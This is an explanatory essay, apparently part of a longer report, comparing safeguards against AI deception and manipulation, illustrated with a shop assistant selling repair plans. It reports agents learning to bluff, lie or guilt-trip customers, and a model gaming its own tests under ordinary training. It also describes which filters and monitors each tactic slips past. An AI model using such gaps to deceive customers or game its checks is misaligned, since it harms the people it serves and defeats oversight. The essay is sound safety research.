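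1. S plays a game with the reference policy, and the algorithm calculates a policy that would earn S the most.
2. A checker runs this candidate through every possible setting and applies the intention-based definition of deception to a chosen proposition $\phi$.
3. If the candidate is deceptive in any setting, S keeps the reference policy. Otherwise the candidate becomes the new reference.

In the war game, the candidate policy is for S to defend every time. The checker rejects this policy because it deceives T when S is weak, so S stays honest and scores an average of 0.1 less per game than it would by always defending.

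Sahbane and colleagues tested both methods on the war game and on a second game, in which S can gain only by influencing T. A number $X$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a switch $Y$ is on one time in ten. S sees both and reports a number to T, who sees neither and bets on $X$. S earns something if T bets correctly. But when the switch is on, S can earn more if T bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2.

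S can either always report $X$ or report the next number whenever the switch is on. T does best by following the report in both cases, because the report is true nine times in ten even under the deceptive policy.

Both methods produced the honest policy in the war game, while an agent trained without them learned to bluff. In the second game, shielding again produced the best honest policy, but the path-specific agent learned nothing useful because, with the arrow to T's bet removed, every report earned it the same reward.

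To illustrate the loss, suppose that S earns 1 for a correct bet and 2 for the wrong bet it prefers when the switch is on.

| Training | S's average payoff | T bets correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1.1 | 90% |
| Shielding | 1.0 | 100% |
| Path-specific, no influence on T | 0.4 | 33% |

A ban on all influence can harm T, the person it is supposed to protect, because T does much worse with an agent that has no reason to inform anyone than with one that occasionally lies.

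The experiment is a proof of concept. Sahbane and colleagues point out that the best policies are easy to find by hand, the games have only one time step, and T's policy is fixed. Checking every setting may become impractical in larger problems, so they suggest sampling settings. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and they don't know how well it converges on good ones. The developer also has to choose $\phi$, and a checker that tests only beliefs about the failure rate would miss a customer's false belief that the assistant was on their side.

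### Later methods for language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes some incentive paths from the training of language models. The method rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, but never for what actually happens later. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did much better on a separate set of tests.

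If we treat each of the shop assistant's replies as a step, MONA would remove the reward for charming a customer for ten minutes so that a later lie would work. It wouldn't prevent a single reply that makes the sale through guilt, because MONA doesn't address undesirable actions that are rewarded immediately. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer whose approval it receives.

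*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to shielding. It trains a second model, the monitor, to read everything an agent did and expose any deception, rather than testing every setting. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's accusations, and confirmed ones reduce the agent's reward. Li and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of this game involves deception if the verifier's errors are small enough, the penalties outweigh the gains from deceiving, and some honest policy does the task as well as possible. In a role-playing test with small Gemma and Qwen models, their method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception.

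This improves on the toy games because nobody has to list the settings or the propositions in advance. But the guarantee covers only what the verifier classifies as deception, so the monitor may have nothing to expose in an open guilt trip.

In the training part of their study, Abdulhai and colleagues penalized models for belief misalignment, their measure of how far a conversation moves the listener from the truth. This reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. The guilt trip in (c) scores 0 on that measure, so the training has the same gap and wouldn't discourage it.

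### Four filters on five messages

Suppose that the shop could filter the assistant's messages in one of four ways:

- A literal-truth filter stops statements that the assistant believes are false.
- A deception check applies the intention-based definition to the customer's belief about the failure rate.
- A non-evidence block applies the route test, so it stops messages that work only by changing the customer's mood, attention or fatigue.
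- A block on all influence stops anything that could change what the customer believes or does.

Literal-truth filters are the easiest to build. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) describes probes that read a model's internal activity to detect statements the model believes are false. The probes explicitly don't target statements that are true but misleading. They still detect many serious kinds of misbehaviour, so the narrow target may be a reasonable engineering choice.

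| Message | Literal-truth filter | Deception check | Non-evidence block | Block on all influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) false 30% | Stopped | Stopped | Passes | Stopped |
| (b) true figure about inspected devices | Passes | Stopped | Passes | Stopped |
| (c) true 10%, then guilt | Passes | Passes | Stopped | Stopped |
| (d) true 10% | Passes | Passes | Passes | Stopped |
| (e) true 10% amid too much detail | Passes | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

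The table assumes that the assistant is trying to make the sale and that a rested customer could have followed the figures in (e).

Only the block on all influence stops every bad message, but it also stops (d), which is plainly true. That message would keep a customer who already believes that 30% of the devices fail from losing 60 on the plan.

The gaps matter more in training than they appear to in the table. Suppose the assistant starts by sending (d), which earns it nothing, and then looks for a message that earns more. The table below compares its commission under shielding and under a path-specific objective that holds the customer's state fixed at what it would be after (d).

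| Message | No safeguard | Shielding against deception | Path-specific, customer's state held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 1 | Rejected | 1 |
| (b) | 1 | Rejected | 1 |
| (c) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (d) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (e) | 1 | Rejected | 0 |

Under shielding, the guilt trip is the only message that both passes and makes a sale, so the assistant learns to send it. The path-specific objective gives no reward for guilt, so the assistant learns to lie or to quote the inspection figure. A developer who measured only the targeted fault would see it disappear in both cases.

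Together, the deception check and the non-evidence block stop (a), (b), (c) and (e) but allow (d). The assistant could then earn a commission honestly if the plan were worth buying, for example at a price of 30. But getting the customer's child excited about the plan would still pass both tests, because the child's disappointment would be real. Both tests also need a good model of the customer, which is much harder to get than a list of false sentences.

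If the arrow from the message to the sale were removed, as Sahbane and colleagues did in their games, the assistant would earn the same whatever it wrote. It would have no reason to lie, but nothing would discourage it from repeating lies it had picked up from human salespeople, so removing the arrow isn't the same as filtering out influence.

### What people would endorse on reflection

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes that a statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs away from the ones they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move their choices away from the ones they would endorse under those conditions. This standard doesn't depend on the speaker's intentions or on how the statement influences people.

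Someone is in semi-ideal conditions if they have received all the relevant information available to humanity, for instance on the public internet, and have had enough time to think about the question or choice. They don't have to reason well. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers can approximate them with real people, without having to decide which beliefs are rational or which choices are good. This is meant to avoid paternalism, because a standard based on what people ought to believe might allow an AI to hide evidence of vaccine side effects to persuade people that vaccines are generally safe.

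Suppose the manufacturer publishes the 10% failure rate, and the customer starts out expecting 20% and would refuse the plan.

- Message (a) moves the customer's estimate to 30%, further from the 10% they would presumably accept after seeing the published figures. It also changes their choice from refusing to buying. It is both deceptive and manipulative.
- Message (b) has the same effects, so it gets the same verdicts even though the figure is true.
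- Message (c) moves the estimate to 10%, so it isn't deceptive about the failure rate. It is manipulative if the customer, on reflection, would say that they shouldn't have bought the plan out of guilt.

The verdict on (c) has an advantage over the route test because the customer decides whether guilt was a good reason to buy. The verdict on (a) shows that something can be "manipulative" in Tarsney's sense without bypassing the customer's reasoning. "Deceptive" concerns the resulting beliefs, and "manipulative" concerns the resulting choices. A half-trusted lie that raises the estimate from 20% to 23.3% but doesn't lead to a sale would be deceptive without being manipulative.

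To apply this standard, evaluators would have to compare what people believe and choose before they see a model's output, after they see it, and after a period of informed reflection, using many people and a wide range of questions. Tarsney estimates that testing one model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and developers can easily produce many variants of a model, each of which might behave differently. Testing on this scale isn't realistic, so Tarsney suggests training "defensive systems" to flag misleading statements and add context. A note explaining why people hand devices in for inspection would help a customer who had read (b). It would help the customer in (c) less, because that customer already knows the relevant facts.

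The conditions are also difficult to specify. If the true failure rate were only in the shop's private data, a fully informed member of the public might still expect 20%. The honest message (d) would then count as deceptive, because it would move the customer away from the belief they would endorse. We could fix this by including what the speaker knows in the conditions, but then evaluators would need access to the shop's data. Someone also has to decide how much time is enough, because giving a customer all the relevant information with too little time could have much the same effect as (e).

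### The wording of the EU ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". For the ban to apply, the techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". They must also lead someone to a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A year later, no authority had announced any enforcement action under the Act's list of prohibited practices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

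The Act defines neither "manipulative" nor "deceptive". *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treats them as separate categories and applies "purposefully" only to manipulative techniques. Manipulative techniques are designed or objectively aim to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or other weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and undermining their choices.

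This resembles the distinction between disturbed judgement and wrong data, but the Act applies the same test of impaired decision-making to both. The ban doesn't cover a lie that someone believes but that doesn't affect any decision. The Act therefore treats successful deception as a way of impairing decisions, much as Noggle does, whereas under the route test the customer in (a) reasoned perfectly well.

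The guidelines also settle some of the disputed conditions for legal purposes. Nobody has to intend the manipulation or deception, so the ban can cover a system that learned such techniques because they improved its performance. A chatbot that makes things up by accident may be exempt, particularly if its provider has warned users and added safeguards. The influence doesn't have to be hidden, so the ban can also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, had used the example of guilt trips to argue that manipulation can be open.

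Franklin and colleagues also criticized the draft for covering changes in behaviour but not in preferences, and the final text still refers to behaviour. An assistant that spent months making a customer anxious about repairs might therefore escape the ban until the anxiety affected a decision. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, similarly doubts that the Act will prevent harm from long chatbot conversations that seem insignificant. The Commission's guidelines mention companion apps that make users emotionally dependent, but an authority would still have to show a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

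The harm condition is the main obstacle in the shop assistant's case. The false figure in (a) fits the Commission's description of a deceptive technique. The true figure in (b) might fit too, since the guidelines cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. The guilt in (c) could count as a manipulative technique. But losing 60 on a repair plan probably isn't significant harm, although the number of customers affected also matters. EU consumer law is therefore more likely to cover most of these messages, because it prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm.
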